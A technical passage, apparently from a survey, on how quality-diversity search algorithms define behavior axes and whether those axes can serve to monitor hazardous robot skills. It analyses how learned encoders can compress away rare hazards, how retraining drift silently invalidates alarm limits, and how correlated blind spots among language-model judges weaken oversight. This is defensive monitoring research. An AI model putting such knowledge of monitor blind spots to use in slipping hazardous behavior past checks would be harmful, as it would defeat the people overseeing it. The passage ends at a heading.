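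In those two mazes, every algorithm driven only by heading made less progress toward the goal than a search on fitness alone, while every algorithm that used final position made more. In the hardest maze, only one of the heading-driven algorithms found a complete route, and it found two in 20 runs. Searching by final position there even produced a better collection of headings than searching by heading did. An algorithm that used both descriptors was among the best at collecting headings in all three mazes.

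A full archive can also wrongly suggest that a run has explored everything. In the easiest maze, three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs driven by heading filled all 1,024 cells, but many of the elites were robots that drove around inside the dead end near the start. If a hazardous skill had required leaving the dead end, a monitor might have found nothing to report in those cells, even though a run on the same task with a better-aligned descriptor could have produced the skill.

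Designers can judge a hazard axis by the same two signs, with hazard in place of fitness. The first sign is then that few cells are mixed. The second is that neighboring bins carry similar risk, so a solution moving up the axis gives some warning before it reaches the limit. In the parcel arm example, speed near the person does fairly well on both. Final position was an excellent search axis in the mazes but does badly on the first sign. A descriptor's record of improving a search is therefore no evidence that it will detect a hazard.

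Bossens and Tarapore's results show how much hand-made axes can differ on a single task. They gave each method 100 million evaluations and at most 4,096 cells, then damaged the arm and counted the target positions it could still reach with the movements in that method's archive.

| Descriptor | Targets reached after damage |
|---|---|
| Final position | 59% |
| Final position, polar coordinates | 58% |
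| Angles across pairs of joints | 61% |
| Averages of neighboring joint angles | 30% |
| Axes evolved for damage recovery | 79% |

The evolved axes did best, which supports the researchers' argument that features a person would not think of may suit a purpose better. But each evolved axis is an output of a small neural network that combines all 14 hand-written features, so a reviewer could not easily tell what a high value meant.

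Jónsson and colleagues found a similar difference in what their searches produced. With slope and rolloff as axes, the search filled 88 percent of its grid and had the highest average fitness of their main configurations. But the sounds were noisy and resembled one another, with an average distance of 0.15, compared with about 0.51 when the axes came from a statistical summary of the 96 audio features. The comparison probably favors the statistical axes, because the researchers appear to have measured distance with the same features used to build those axes. The runs with automatically built axes filled only 16 to 23 percent of the slope and rolloff grid, missing most of the cells that the search with hand-made axes filled. A hazard that one run produces often might therefore hardly ever appear in another.

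### The case for and against hand design

The main advantage of a hand-made axis is that people can read it. A reviewer who sees "1.8 meters per second, 5 centimeters from the person" knows roughly what happened and can argue about whether the limit is right. The number also keeps its meaning within and across runs, as long as the formula stays the same and does not depend on the rest of the population. An auditor can recompute the number from the recording and trace a false alarm to a particular margin or bin edge.

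The quantity may still be a poor proxy for the harm. The parcel arm's axis measures speed near a marked spot, but injuries depend on where the person is. If people at the depot start standing half a meter to the left, the axis will keep producing plausible values for a spot where no one stands. The archive would not reveal the mistake, so someone has to check at the depot where people stand. A proxy can also become less reliable if the algorithm selects solutions by it.

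Hand-designed axes also cover only the harms that someone thought of. For example, the arm could throw the parcel at the person by letting go of it mid-movement. If the arm itself stayed more than 20 centimeters from the spot, the speed axis would read zero. A designer who thinks of this can also measure the parcel's speed near the person. A language model might help by suggesting harms or drafting the measurement code, but someone would still have to check both.

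Measurements can be added without multiplying the number of cells if they stay out of the grid. Bossens and Tarapore's database stored all 14 features for each solution it kept, while only four axes defined each evolved archive. A hazard designer could likewise log dozens of quantities as recorded axes, which the algorithm never uses for selection. If someone thinks of the thrown parcel after the run ends, they can look for it in the log, but only if the simulator recorded how the parcel moved.

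## Learning axes from behavior data without labels

The raw recordings of a run contain information that no one has thought to measure. An encoder, a learned function that compresses a record of behavior into a few numbers, can turn those recordings into axes without anyone naming a harm or labeling an example. A parcel thrown at a person might stand out on such an axis even if no designer had thought of throwing. But most encoders keep whatever varies most across the recordings, so they may drop a hazard that accounts for little of the variation.

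### How AURORA learns its axes

The usual point of comparison is AURORA, short for Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* introduced it in 2019, and Grillotti and Cully refined it. A run goes through these steps:

1. Run a batch of random solutions and save a raw sensor record s for each, such as a camera picture or an object's position over time.
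2. Train an encoder E on these records.
3. Use the encoder's output, b = E(s), as each solution's descriptor.
4. Run an ordinary QD search with these descriptors for a number of iterations.
5. Retrain the encoder on the records of the solutions now in the archive.
6. Recompute every stored descriptor with the new encoder, sort the archive again and go back to step 4.

The encoder can be a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the records vary most. It can also be one half of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the encoder compresses a record and a decoder D tries to rebuild it. Training lowers the average reconstruction error, ‖s − D(E(s))‖², which measures how far the rebuilt record is from the original. Nothing in this formula refers to harm. (Some algorithms, such as TAXONS, also use the error to choose which solutions to keep.)

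AURORA uses an unstructured archive, but a learned space has no natural scale, so no single distance threshold l suits every run. Grillotti and Cully adjust it at each iteration by

l ← l · (1 + K · (n − N))

where n is the current number of solutions, N is the desired number and K is a small constant. They retrain the encoder at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, with longer and longer gaps, because the archive changes most at the start.

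The training data in step 5 come only from the archive. A hazardous solution that the algorithm has rejected or replaced therefore does not affect the new axes, even if a monitor has logged it.

People also still choose what to record. In two of their tasks, Grillotti and Cully gave the encoder a single picture taken from above at the end of the trial. That picture would miss the parcel arm's swing, just as final position does. A hazard monitor needs a fuller record that covers the whole trial. Their follow-up, *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022), encoded this kind of record for a six-legged robot, with 18 joint and body measurements taken at 30 moments, or 540 numbers per solution.

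### Early results

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged walking robot and the arm that knocks a puck around a table, with 20 runs of each variant. The comparison algorithm used a hand-written descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck. AURORA covered nearly as much of the range of final positions as the comparison algorithm in all three tasks, without being given position as a descriptor. On the puck task, AURORA's solutions had lower fitness, but the puck took more varied routes to each part of the table.

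The walking robot gives the best evidence that a learned axis can reveal behavior nobody asked for. The hand-written descriptor recorded only the robot's final position, while the picture AURORA learned from also showed its body's tilt. When the learned descriptor had more than two numbers, AURORA's archives covered more combinations of pitch and roll than the hand-written descriptor's did. In some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back. Two-number descriptors led to fewer orientations than longer ones, which suggests that they had no room to encode tilt.

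*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige et al., 2022) compared AURORA with MAP-Elites, which used hand-made descriptors. Each method was trained five times per task, for two hours each time on one graphics processor. The QD score is the total fitness of all elites after sorting them into cells by the hand-made axes. The table gives AURORA's median score as a share of the MAP-Elites score. The ant, walker and half-cheetah are standard simulated legged robots.

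| Task | AURORA's QD score, hand-made descriptors = 100% |
|---|---|
| Ant, running past a trap | 78% |
| Ant, crossing a maze | 73% |
| Point, crossing a maze | 109% |
| Ant, running forward | 64% |
| Ant, moving in any direction | 132% |
| Walker, running forward | 71% |
| Half-cheetah, running forward | 80% |

Hand-made descriptors scored best on five of the seven tasks. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that the score favors these descriptors, because MAP-Elites searched along the same axes that the score uses. They also changed gravity, weakened a leg or moved the target, and then looked for the stored skill that still worked best. These tests do not use the axes for scoring, and AURORA did almost as well on them as the hand-made descriptors.

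### VQ-Elites and AutoQD

Two methods from 2025 changed how the algorithm builds its axes. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) replaced AURORA's unstructured archive with a grid that the encoder learns. The encoder is part of a vector-quantized autoencoder, which keeps a list of typical encodings called a codebook. Each codebook entry becomes the center of a cell, as cluster centers do in CVT-MAP-Elites. The experiments used 400 or 2,000 cells. Every five iterations, the algorithm retrains the network, replaces the grid with the new codebook and sorts the archive again.

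In an open room, VQ-Elites and MAP-Elites with hand-made axes both covered nearly all the positions a wheeled robot could reach, but MAP-Elites had the better QD score. VQ-Elites did better in an L-shaped room and on a robot arm with restricted joints. In both cases, a hand-made grid contains many cells that no solution can reach, while the learned grid's cells lie where behavior has occurred. This placement also means a behavior seen only a few times may not get its own cell.

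Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, started from how much time a controller spends in each combination of state and action. At the start of a run, AutoQD draws 100 random wave-shaped functions of the state s and action a,

φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/100) · cos(wᵢ · [s, a] + βᵢ)

and averages each one over the controller's trials, with somewhat more weight on early moments. The result is a list ψ of 100 numbers. Controllers that divide their time similarly get similar lists. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that, with enough functions and trials, distances between the lists approximate a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

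A linear map then reduces the 100 numbers to a four-number descriptor. AutoQD refits this map five times during a run of 500 iterations, using a version of PCA that gives high-fitness solutions more weight. The parcel arm's swing would count heavily in the fit because it is fast, while a controller that dropped the parcel on someone halfway would count for very little. The weighting may have only a small effect, since removing it made no significant difference to the search in a test on a walking robot.

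The comparison below again uses QD scores measured along hand-made axes, averaged over three runs. One version of AURORA encodes only the last state of a trial, and the other encodes the whole sequence.

| Task | AutoQD | AURORA, last state | AURORA, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 198% | 3% | 11% |
| Half-cheetah | 124% | 46% | 46% |
| Hopper | 153% | 88% | 113% |
| Swimmer | 192% | 73% | 93% |
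| Walker | 161% | 68% | 114% |
| Bipedal walker | 336% | 166% | 186% |

*Hand-made descriptors = 100%.*

AutoQD scored higher than the hand-made descriptors on all six tasks, even though the scoring favored the hand-made descriptors. The VQ-Elites and AutoQD papers use different tasks, so their results do not show which method is better.

AURORA's scores vary so much between studies that any single figure deserves caution. It reached 64 percent of the hand-made score on a running ant in 2022, but at most 11 percent on an ant in 2025. The two studies used different simulators, search algorithms and encoders. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis could not reproduce AURORA's published results, although they used the original settings and contacted the people who ran the experiments.

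### Behavioral foundation models

A behavioral foundation model is a single controller trained on a large dataset of unlabeled behavior and steered with a short code z. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, froze such a model and had the QD algorithm search over its codes. Each code has 50 numbers, while the neural networks that the algorithm would otherwise mutate have about 20,000 weights. The method changes the search space but not the descriptor, so people still have to supply the descriptor's axes.

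The searches over codes had the highest QD scores on 18 tasks in four simulated environments. Their lead was modest for running robots, but the searches over network weights scored close to zero when an ant had to cross a maze or a robot arm had to move a cube. A run with a foundation model could therefore discover skills, including hazardous ones, that an ordinary search of the same length would miss.

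The run also cannot discover behaviors outside the frozen model's code space. This limit is weak protection, because the models worked best when their training data came from wide random exploration. A monitor could log z as an axis that keeps its meaning throughout the run. This use is untested, and z identifies the controller but does not record what happened in a particular trial.

### How compression can erase a hazard

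Suppose the parcel arm's records contain three uncorrelated features. Two are the scaled coordinates of the parcel's final position, with variances of 1.0 and 0.8. The third is the arm's top speed near the person, and it is the only feature that indicates the hazard. This speed is 3 meters per second in one movement out of 900 and zero in the others, so its variance is only about 0.01.

A linear encoder with two outputs has the lowest reconstruction error when it keeps the two directions with the most variance. Here those are the coordinates, so it keeps

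(1.0 + 0.8) / (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.01) = 99.4%

of the variance and drops the speed completely. The descriptor is then just final position again, which cannot reveal the swing. An engineer who checked the encoder would see an excellent score. More training would not help either, because swapping the weaker coordinate for the speed would raise the error from 0.01 to 0.8.

The encoder would pick up the swing only after it had become common, which is far too late for an early warning. If a share p of movements pass the person at speed v and the rest stay away, the variance of the speed feature is p(1 − p)v². With v = 3, the variance exceeds 0.8 once p reaches about 10 percent. The swing would therefore have to spread from one movement in 900 to about one in ten before the encoder gave it an axis.

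The outcome also depends on units. Measured in centimeters per second, the same speeds have a variance of about 100, and the encoder would keep the speed and drop one of the coordinates. Rescaling every feature to a variance of 1 makes all three equal, so chance would determine whether the encoder keeps the speed. Someone who suspects that a measurement matters can give it more weight, but that brings back some of the hand design that learned axes were supposed to replace.

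Neural encoders can fit more into two numbers than PCA can, but a low average error still says little about rare events. Grillotti and Cully write the diversity of recorded behavior as

H(s) = H(b) + H(s|b)

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied something is, and H(s|b) is the information about the record that the descriptor loses. They use the equation to explain why AURORA works: training the encoder reduces the loss, and the search then makes the descriptors more varied. But whether a movement is the one in 900 that swings past the person amounts to only about 0.013 bits per movement on average. An encoder can lose all of that and barely increase H(s|b).

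AutoQD also handles short events poorly because it averages over time. If the arm spends 0.2 seconds of a four-second movement inside the person's spot, those moments make up about 5 percent of the average. The hand-made speed axis takes the maximum over the movement, so a short pass counts in full.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis saw something like this erasure on the walker, where AutoQD concentrated on gaits that varied the lower joints and neglected movements of the upper body. They suspect that AutoQD found stable gaits early and that its four-number descriptor then captured only variations on them. The hand-made descriptors, which recorded foot contact, produced a more varied collection on this task, although AutoQD's results differed a lot between runs.

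### When a learned axis reveals an unnamed hazard

A learned axis can reveal a hazard if the hazard changes many parts of the record at once. When the six-legged robot rolls onto its back, for example, much of the picture changes. A thrown parcel would be in a different position from a carried one at dozens of recorded moments, so an encoder given the parcel's whole path has a fair chance of separating throws from carries, provided throws are common enough to affect the training.

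The encoder can also capture a hazard indirectly, by keeping a feature that correlates with it. If most of the swings happened to end in one corner of the floor, final position would reveal them. That correlation might hold only for the current run, since a later mutation could make the same swing end in a different corner.

A longer descriptor also helps. In the three-feature example, a third output would preserve the speed perfectly. Recorded axes need no grid, so a monitor could run its own encoder with 50 outputs alongside the search's encoder with four. But it would be harder to find a useful alarm limit among 50 unnamed numbers.

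The choice of training records also affects the learned axes. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis noticed that repetitive early data biased their network, so they removed near-duplicate pictures. The same filter would give rare behavior more weight. If it reduced 900 movements to 50 distinct ones and kept the swing, the variance of the speed feature would rise from 0.01 to about 0.18, which is still well below 0.8.

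Even when an encoder learns an axis that separates hazardous movements from others, it doesn't label what the axis measures. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis had to watch recordings of the half-cheetah to discover that many controllers made it slide along the ground with small, rapid leg movements. A reviewer of the parcel arm would likewise have to watch movements from different parts of an axis to learn what a high value meant, and then judge whether it was dangerous.

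### Drift after retraining

Retraining the encoder changes what its numbers mean, a problem known as encoder drift. Grillotti and Cully note that every round of training alters the whole descriptor space, which is why AURORA recomputes all the descriptors in its archive. This keeps the archive consistent with the new encoder, but an alarm limit set before retraining still refers to the old one. Logged descriptors of discarded solutions also refer to the old encoder, and they can be recomputed only if the raw records were kept.

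AutoQD's refitting shows how this can happen even when an axis continues to measure the same thing. After each refit, it rescales every axis so that the 5th percentile of the solutions in the archive lands at −1 and the 95th at 1:

b = −1 + 2(x − q₅) / (q₉₅ − q₅)

Suppose x is the arm's speed near the person, and the two percentiles are 0 and 2 meters per second. A swing at 3 meters per second gets a value of 2.0, which triggers an alarm set at 1.0. The search then finds many faster movements, and the 95th percentile rises to 4 meters per second. After the refit, the same swing gets a value of 0.5 and doesn't trigger the alarm, because a value of 1.0 now corresponds to 4 meters per second instead of 2. As fast movements become more common, refitting raises the speed needed to trigger the alarm.

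Refitting usually changes the direction of the axis too. PCA does not fix the sign of an axis, so high and low values can swap. In VQ-Elites, the cell centers also move, so cell 137 may then cover a different group of behaviors from the one used to estimate its hazard rate.

Drift can also affect which solutions stay in the archive. According to *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, retraining often gives similar descriptors to controllers that previously had different ones, and the algorithm then keeps only the best of them. The archive could lose a hazardous elite this way, or keep it and lose the harmless alternatives.

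Methods differ in how often they relearn their axes. On its schedule, AURORA retrains 54 times in 15,000 iterations, while AutoQD refits its map five times in 500. VQ-Elites retrains 600 times in 3,000 iterations, although each retraining should change the axes less as the network converges.

### Keeping alarm limits meaningful

These remedies are proposals, since the QD experiments above did not test them for hazard monitoring. The simplest is to keep a frozen copy of the encoder beside the live one. The live encoder keeps learning and guides the search, while the frozen copy computes the recorded axes for every new solution. This requires one extra calculation per solution, but an alarm limit on a frozen axis always refers to the same measurement.

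However, a frozen encoder gets out of date. If the archive contained no throws when the encoder was copied, the copy may encode a thrown parcel much like a carried one. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis describe the same weakness in encoders that are still learning, which can represent newly found behavior badly until they have trained on it. The monitor could periodically add a new frozen copy and keep the old ones running, each with its own limits.

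Another option is to re-encode a fixed set of reference recordings after every retraining. Suppose reviewers have judged 40 recordings and found 10 hazardous. After one retraining, the hazardous recordings all have values above 2.1 on one axis and the harmless ones stay below 1.4, so the monitor can set its limit between them. After the next retraining, the hazardous recordings lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with harmless ones on both sides. No single limit on that axis now separates the two groups, and the monitor should report that the alarm has stopped working. This check only covers the kinds of hazard in the reference set.

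AutoQD's axes would be fairly easy to freeze, because its random functions stay the same for the whole run and only the linear map changes. A monitor could save the 100 averaged numbers for each solution and apply the original map to all of them. It would also have to freeze AutoQD's rescaling of sensor readings, which the algorithm adjusts as it collects more behavior data.

With less frequent retraining, the limits would need checking less often. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis found that VQ-Elites performed about as well when they retrained it every 100 iterations, with more training each time, as when they retrained it every five. But Grillotti and Cully saw coverage fall on the six-legged robot when the gaps between retraining grew too long. The right interval probably depends on how quickly the search finds new behavior.

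All of these remedies work better if the monitor saves the raw records, since it can then encode old solutions again with any encoder, including one trained after an incident. At four bytes per number, the puck's 100-number path would take about 4 gigabytes for ten million solutions. The small color pictures from the walking task have 12,288 numbers each and would take around 120 gigabytes at one byte per number.

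## Learning axes from human and model judgments

An encoder trained only on recordings keeps whatever varies most. People can often point out the differences that matter to them, even when they could not write a formula for them, and an encoder can learn from these judgments. Language models can make the same kind of judgment or write the formula themselves.

### Comparing three solutions

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, describe a method called QDHF that learns a descriptor from simple comparisons. A rater looks at a reference solution x₁ and picks which of two others is more like it. Suppose the rater picks x₂ over x₃. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three descriptors and D is the distance between two of them, the loss is

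L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

The loss is zero once z₃ is farther than z₂ from the reference z₁ by at least the margin m. Until then, training pulls z₁ and z₂ together and pushes z₁ and z₃ apart. After enough comparisons, distances between descriptors roughly match the raters' judgments of difference, and each component of z can serve as an axis.

The encoder in these experiments is a linear map from precomputed features to two numbers. QDHF trains it at the start of the run and again 10, 25 and 50 percent of the way through, each time with a quarter of the comparisons. The later comparisons use solutions from the current archive. Alarm limits would need checking after each update, as with AURORA.

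Despite the method's name, a program rather than people compared the robot movements. For an arm with ten joints and a robot in a maze, it calculated which solution ended closer to the reference, giving 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. The experiments therefore tested whether QDHF could recover final position from comparisons alone. The table gives QD scores measured along the true position axes, first for everything a run found and then for its final archive.

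| Descriptor | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best of four variants) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, trained only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Hand-made (final position) | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

QDHF searched almost as well as the hand-made descriptor. The final archives matter more for monitoring, because their quality depends on how closely the learned axes match the true ones. QDHF's final archive scored well above AURORA's on the arm task, but in the maze it scored no better than AURORA's and about half as high as the hand-made descriptor's.

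The features also made the task easier. For the arm, they were sines and cosines from which a linear map can compute the gripper's position exactly, and for the maze, they already included the final position. The parcel arm's top speed near the person is not a linear function of its recorded positions, so learning it would require a more flexible encoder. Ding and colleagues note that their method allows one.

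To simulate raters' mistakes, Ding and colleagues also flipped some of the answers in the arm experiment at random. With 20 percent flipped, the score for all solutions found fell only from 72.5 to 62.6, but the final archive's score fell from 56.4 to 35.4. Random flips are a mild kind of error because collecting more answers can average them out, which will not work if every rater overlooks the same danger.

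### Picking the most and least similar pairs

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, ask for slightly more. Their method, DivHF, shows a rater three solutions and asks which pair is most alike and which pair is least alike. If those are (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₃), the loss is

L = −log [ exp(λs₁₂) / (exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃)) ]

where s₁₂ is the cosine similarity of the first two descriptors and λ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Unlike QDHF's loss, this one never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps separating the two pairs.

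A program again took the place of the raters, answering 25,000 triples for each of four simulated robots based on how much of the time each foot touched the ground. On new triples, the DivHF descriptor identified both pairs correctly 31 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the robot. Random guessing would be right one time in six. An autoencoder scored 17 to 37 percent, and the same network trained with QDHF's loss scored 31 to 61 percent.

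The hand-made foot-contact descriptor still produced QD scores about two and a half times as high as DivHF's on average. Accuracy was lowest on the humanoid robot, at 31 percent, even though every answer was correct and the true axes were simple. DivHF had to learn from whole trajectories rather than convenient features, which is probably closer to the situation of someone who cannot yet describe a hazard. Wang, Xue and colleagues list the number of questions as a limitation, and accuracy fell when they cut it to 10,000.

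### What raters should compare

Similarity between movements is a poor measure of danger. Suppose x₁ is the parcel arm's fast swing through the person's spot. Movement x₂ goes safely around the person and leaves the parcel in the same place as x₁, while x₃ is another fast swing through the spot that ends in a far corner. The current distances are D(z₁, z₂) = 0.6 and D(z₁, z₃) = 0.9, and the margin is 0.5.

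A rater who judges by where the parcel lands picks x₂. The loss is then 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.2, and training moves the swing closer to the safe route and away from the other swing, which makes mixed cells more likely. A rater who judges by the danger to the person picks x₃. The loss is then 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.8, and training moves the two swings closer together.

The wording of the question put to raters matters a great deal. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million votes on 24,342 sets of three images, asking raters to pick the odd one out in a named respect such as color or pose. Two raters agreed 67.5 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for chance. DreamSim, a similarity model that does not use the named respect, agreed with a rater only 50.5 percent of the time. A model the researchers trained on the votes came within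 2.8 percentage points of the agreement between raters.

Ding and colleagues also used DreamSim in their one experiment based on human judgments. DreamSim, trained on about 20,000 human-labeled image triples, supplied 10,000 predicted human judgments while QDHF searched for varied images. In a blind comparison, people found QDHF's images more varied than the baseline's 67 percent of the time and less varied 25 percent of the time. On a prompt for city centers, though, QDHF produced little visible variety beyond day and night, probably because DreamSim did not generalize to different kinds of cityscape.

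These results come from images, and neither group of researchers tested danger. We therefore have no measurements of whether raters can reliably judge how dangerous a robot's movement is, or whether axes built from their answers would detect that danger. Drawing the person's position into the video would probably help raters.

Rare hazards also create a sampling problem. If one movement in 900 is a swing, only about three of 1,000 random triples will include one. A rater can call two swings alike only if both appear in the same triple, which would happen about once in 270,000 triples. Researchers would have to add known or suspected hazards to the triples deliberately. If raters can already recognize the hazard, it may be simpler to ask them for yes-or-no labels and train a classifier to predict h(x). Comparisons are more useful when raters can tell that two movements are dangerous in the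 same way but cannot say where the limit lies.

People can also label only a limited number of movements. Ding and colleagues paid one cent per evaluation in their image survey, and at that rate 25,000 comparisons would cost $250. But watching three four-second movements takes 12 seconds, so 25,000 triples would take about 83 hours of viewing. Ten million single movements would take about 11,000 hours, so people could label enough movements to train an encoder but could not watch the whole run.

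### Concentrating the archive on a chosen concern

Another approach leaves the encoder's loss alone and changes how the algorithm measures distance. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, added this step to AURORA and called the result RUDA. Every ten iterations, a program picks the stored solutions that are most useful for a chosen task and adds them to a buffer of up to 200. Each solution x then gets a relevance score r(x), which is one divided by its average descriptor distance to its 15 nearest neighbors in the buffer. The new distance is

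d(x, y) = r(x) · ‖b(x) − b(y)‖

Near the buffer, r is large and solutions count as farther apart, so more of them fit into the archive. If the admission threshold is 0.5, a new solution must be at least 0.5 away from its nearest neighbor in the original space when r = 1, but only 0.05 away when r = 10.

One of the tasks could easily be a hazard. The program picked solutions in which a six-legged robot came closest to ending on its back, and most of the archive then clustered around those solutions. Reviewers studying how the robot falls would have many examples.

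The encoder trains on the archive, so it would also get more examples and could give a rare hazard an axis much sooner. However, a serious side effect is that the run would become better at producing the hazard, because RUDA picks parents at random from the archive and most of them would be hazardous. Grillotti and Cully think the same bias explains why RUDA found faster gaits when the task was to move forward.

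On two tasks, concentrating on one concern also left RUDA's archives with fewer kinds of gait overall than AURORA's, so a run focused on one hazard might be worse at revealing another. Someone or something must also be able to identify the hazardous solutions. In the falling task, the program did this using the angle of the robot's body, which a monitor could check directly.

A safer variation, which no one appears to have tested, would leave the search unchanged and add extra copies of hazardous recordings to the training data of a separate encoder. This would give the monitor an axis more sensitive to the hazard without leading the algorithm to produce more hazardous behavior.

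### Descriptors written by a language model

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* tests the most direct use of a model's judgment. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and a list of what the simulator can measure, including the positions and orientations of the gripper and the object, and which things are touching. It returns Python functions for four moments and four quantities. For grasping a mug, the moments are the first step, the first contact, when the mug leaves the table, and the last step. The quantities are the gripper's position, the gripper's orientation, the mug's position, and whether the mug is touching the gripper or the floor.

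Combining every moment with every quantity gives 16 descriptors. Each has its own grid, and the algorithm tries to place every new solution in every grid and takes parents from all the grids. The table shows how many cells of an expert's grid each method filled, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Expert's descriptor | One descriptor from GPT-4o | Sixteen from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
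| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The sixteen descriptors did at least as well as the expert's on every task, even when judged by the expert's own axes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the expert had only one grid. The fitness functions also differed, so the descriptors may not explain the whole gap. Results varied widely between runs on the harder tasks. The researchers expect the expert's descriptor to cover more of its own grid in runs longer than 50 generations.

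None of this measures hazard detection, and the setup would make detecting hazards difficult. The list of measurements does not include speed, force or anything about a person. Each function that computes a quantity receives data from a single moment, so it could not calculate speed from two positions. If a movement misses the mug, there is no first contact, and the function for that moment returns nothing.

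To build hazard axes, a researcher could add the missing measurements, let the functions read the whole recording, and ask the model to list ways the movement could injure someone before it writes any code. This is only a proposal, but a reviewer could read the resulting formula and test it on movements already known to be safe or hazardous, as with a hand-made axis. The model would also be needed only once per task, because evaluating each new solution would only require running the code.

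### Language models as judges

A model can instead examine every solution and place it on an axis. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) does this with short texts. For example, it uses a language model to judge whether a story is romance or horror, and the probabilities of the two answers determine the story's bin. In a small study with six annotators, the model's label matched a person's 73 percent of the time, as often as two people's labels matched each other. When both people gave the same label, the model's label matched theirs 82 percent of the time.

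Today's models are much stronger, and a model may know of more ways to get hurt than a rater would think of. But the experiment concerned genre and did not measure whether a model would recognize a hazardous skill. The axes also still depend on what someone asks. The researchers found that searching for stories with different heroes often meant neglecting how the characters dealt with each other, which nobody had included as an axis.

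They suggested using several models in the hope that their blind spots would be uncorrelated, but later evidence is discouraging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer also share more mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of models judging the same claims and found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not reduce the blind spot.

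For example, suppose each of two models misses 20 percent of hazardous movements. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. The correlation between errors in that last study was about 0.25. If misses of hazards were correlated to the same degree, both models would miss

0.04 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percent

or twice as many. A second model would still help, but much less than it appears to on paper.

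Shared training data is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made correlated errors when grading text. It lists shared assumptions from training, unclear grading conventions and overly literal reading as possible reasons, but its data could not separate them. All of these studies used text, so how much models' blind spots overlap on hazardous skills is also unmeasured.

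Each model label costs money, as each human label does. At an assumed price of one cent per call, judging all ten million solutions in a large run would cost $100,000, far more than labeling enough triples to train an encoder. To save money, the monitor could call the model only for solutions that a cheaper axis has flagged. That would reduce false alarms, but the model would never examine a hazard that the cheaper axis missed.

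## Choosing whether a hazard axis steers the search or only records

A designer with a usable hazard axis, whether hand-made or learned, must still decide whether the QD algorithm uses it to steer the search or only records it. A search axis helps define the archive's cells, so it influences which solutions survive and breed, while a recorded axis only adds a number to the log. The choice matters because MAP-Elites searches for the best possible solution for every cell, including the cells that represent harm.

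### Hazardous cells as targets

Mouret and Clune give the example of a search over robot designs with height, weight and energy use as axes. The algorithm looks for the fastest robot that is tall, heavy and efficient, the fastest that is tall, heavy and inefficient, and so on for every combination. If the parcel arm's grid included the speed axis, the algorithm would also optimize hazardous skills. For each of 400 positions, it would look for the quickest delivery in which the arm passes the person at more than 1 meter per second.

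With five speed bins, the grid has 2,000 cells, and MAP-Elites picks parents from the filled cells with equal probability. Once the archive is full, the top speed bin holds 400 of those cells, so 20 percent of parents come from it on average. When the axis was only recorded, 4 percent of the controllers evaluated fell in that bin.

One of the two percentages is a share of parents, and the other is a share of evaluated controllers. With a recorded axis, the share of parents that are fast swings depends on how many position cells have a swing as their elite. If swings hold 16 of the 400 cells, the share is 4 percent. But the arm's fitness function rewards speed, so swings could win many more cells, and if they win 200, half of all parents are swings. Adding the search axis would then reduce their share, because it reserves cells for the slower, safe routes that swings would otherwise replace,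 as well as for the swings.

Progress in harmless cells would probably help the hazardous ones too. MAP-Elites often improves a cell by mutating a solution from a distant cell, which Mouret and Clune call goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that targeted one cell at a time.

The closest test of a hazard axis used for search comes from mathematics. In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) ran MAP-Elites on 18 benchmark problems whose solutions must obey up to four constraints. Each constraint became an axis with five bins, from no violation to a violation greater than 1. The maps show how much better a solution can score by violating each constraint. For the parcel arm, such a map would show how many seconds the arm saves by passing close to the person, and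 therefore how strongly the fitness function favors the hazard.

The drawback is that most cells in these maps hold solutions that violate at least one constraint. On a problem with two inequality constraints, 1 of the 25 cells was feasible, meaning its solutions satisfied every constraint. On a problem with two inequalities and two equations, 4 of 625 cells were feasible. With ten variables and the simplest settings, the algorithm found a feasible solution in all 25 runs on the first problem but in only 4 of 25 on the second. Equations are hard to satisfy anyway, so the number of cells may explain only part of the gap. Fioravanzo and Iacca suspect that the search used too many evaluations on solutions that violated constraints.

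### Five ways to use the same measurement

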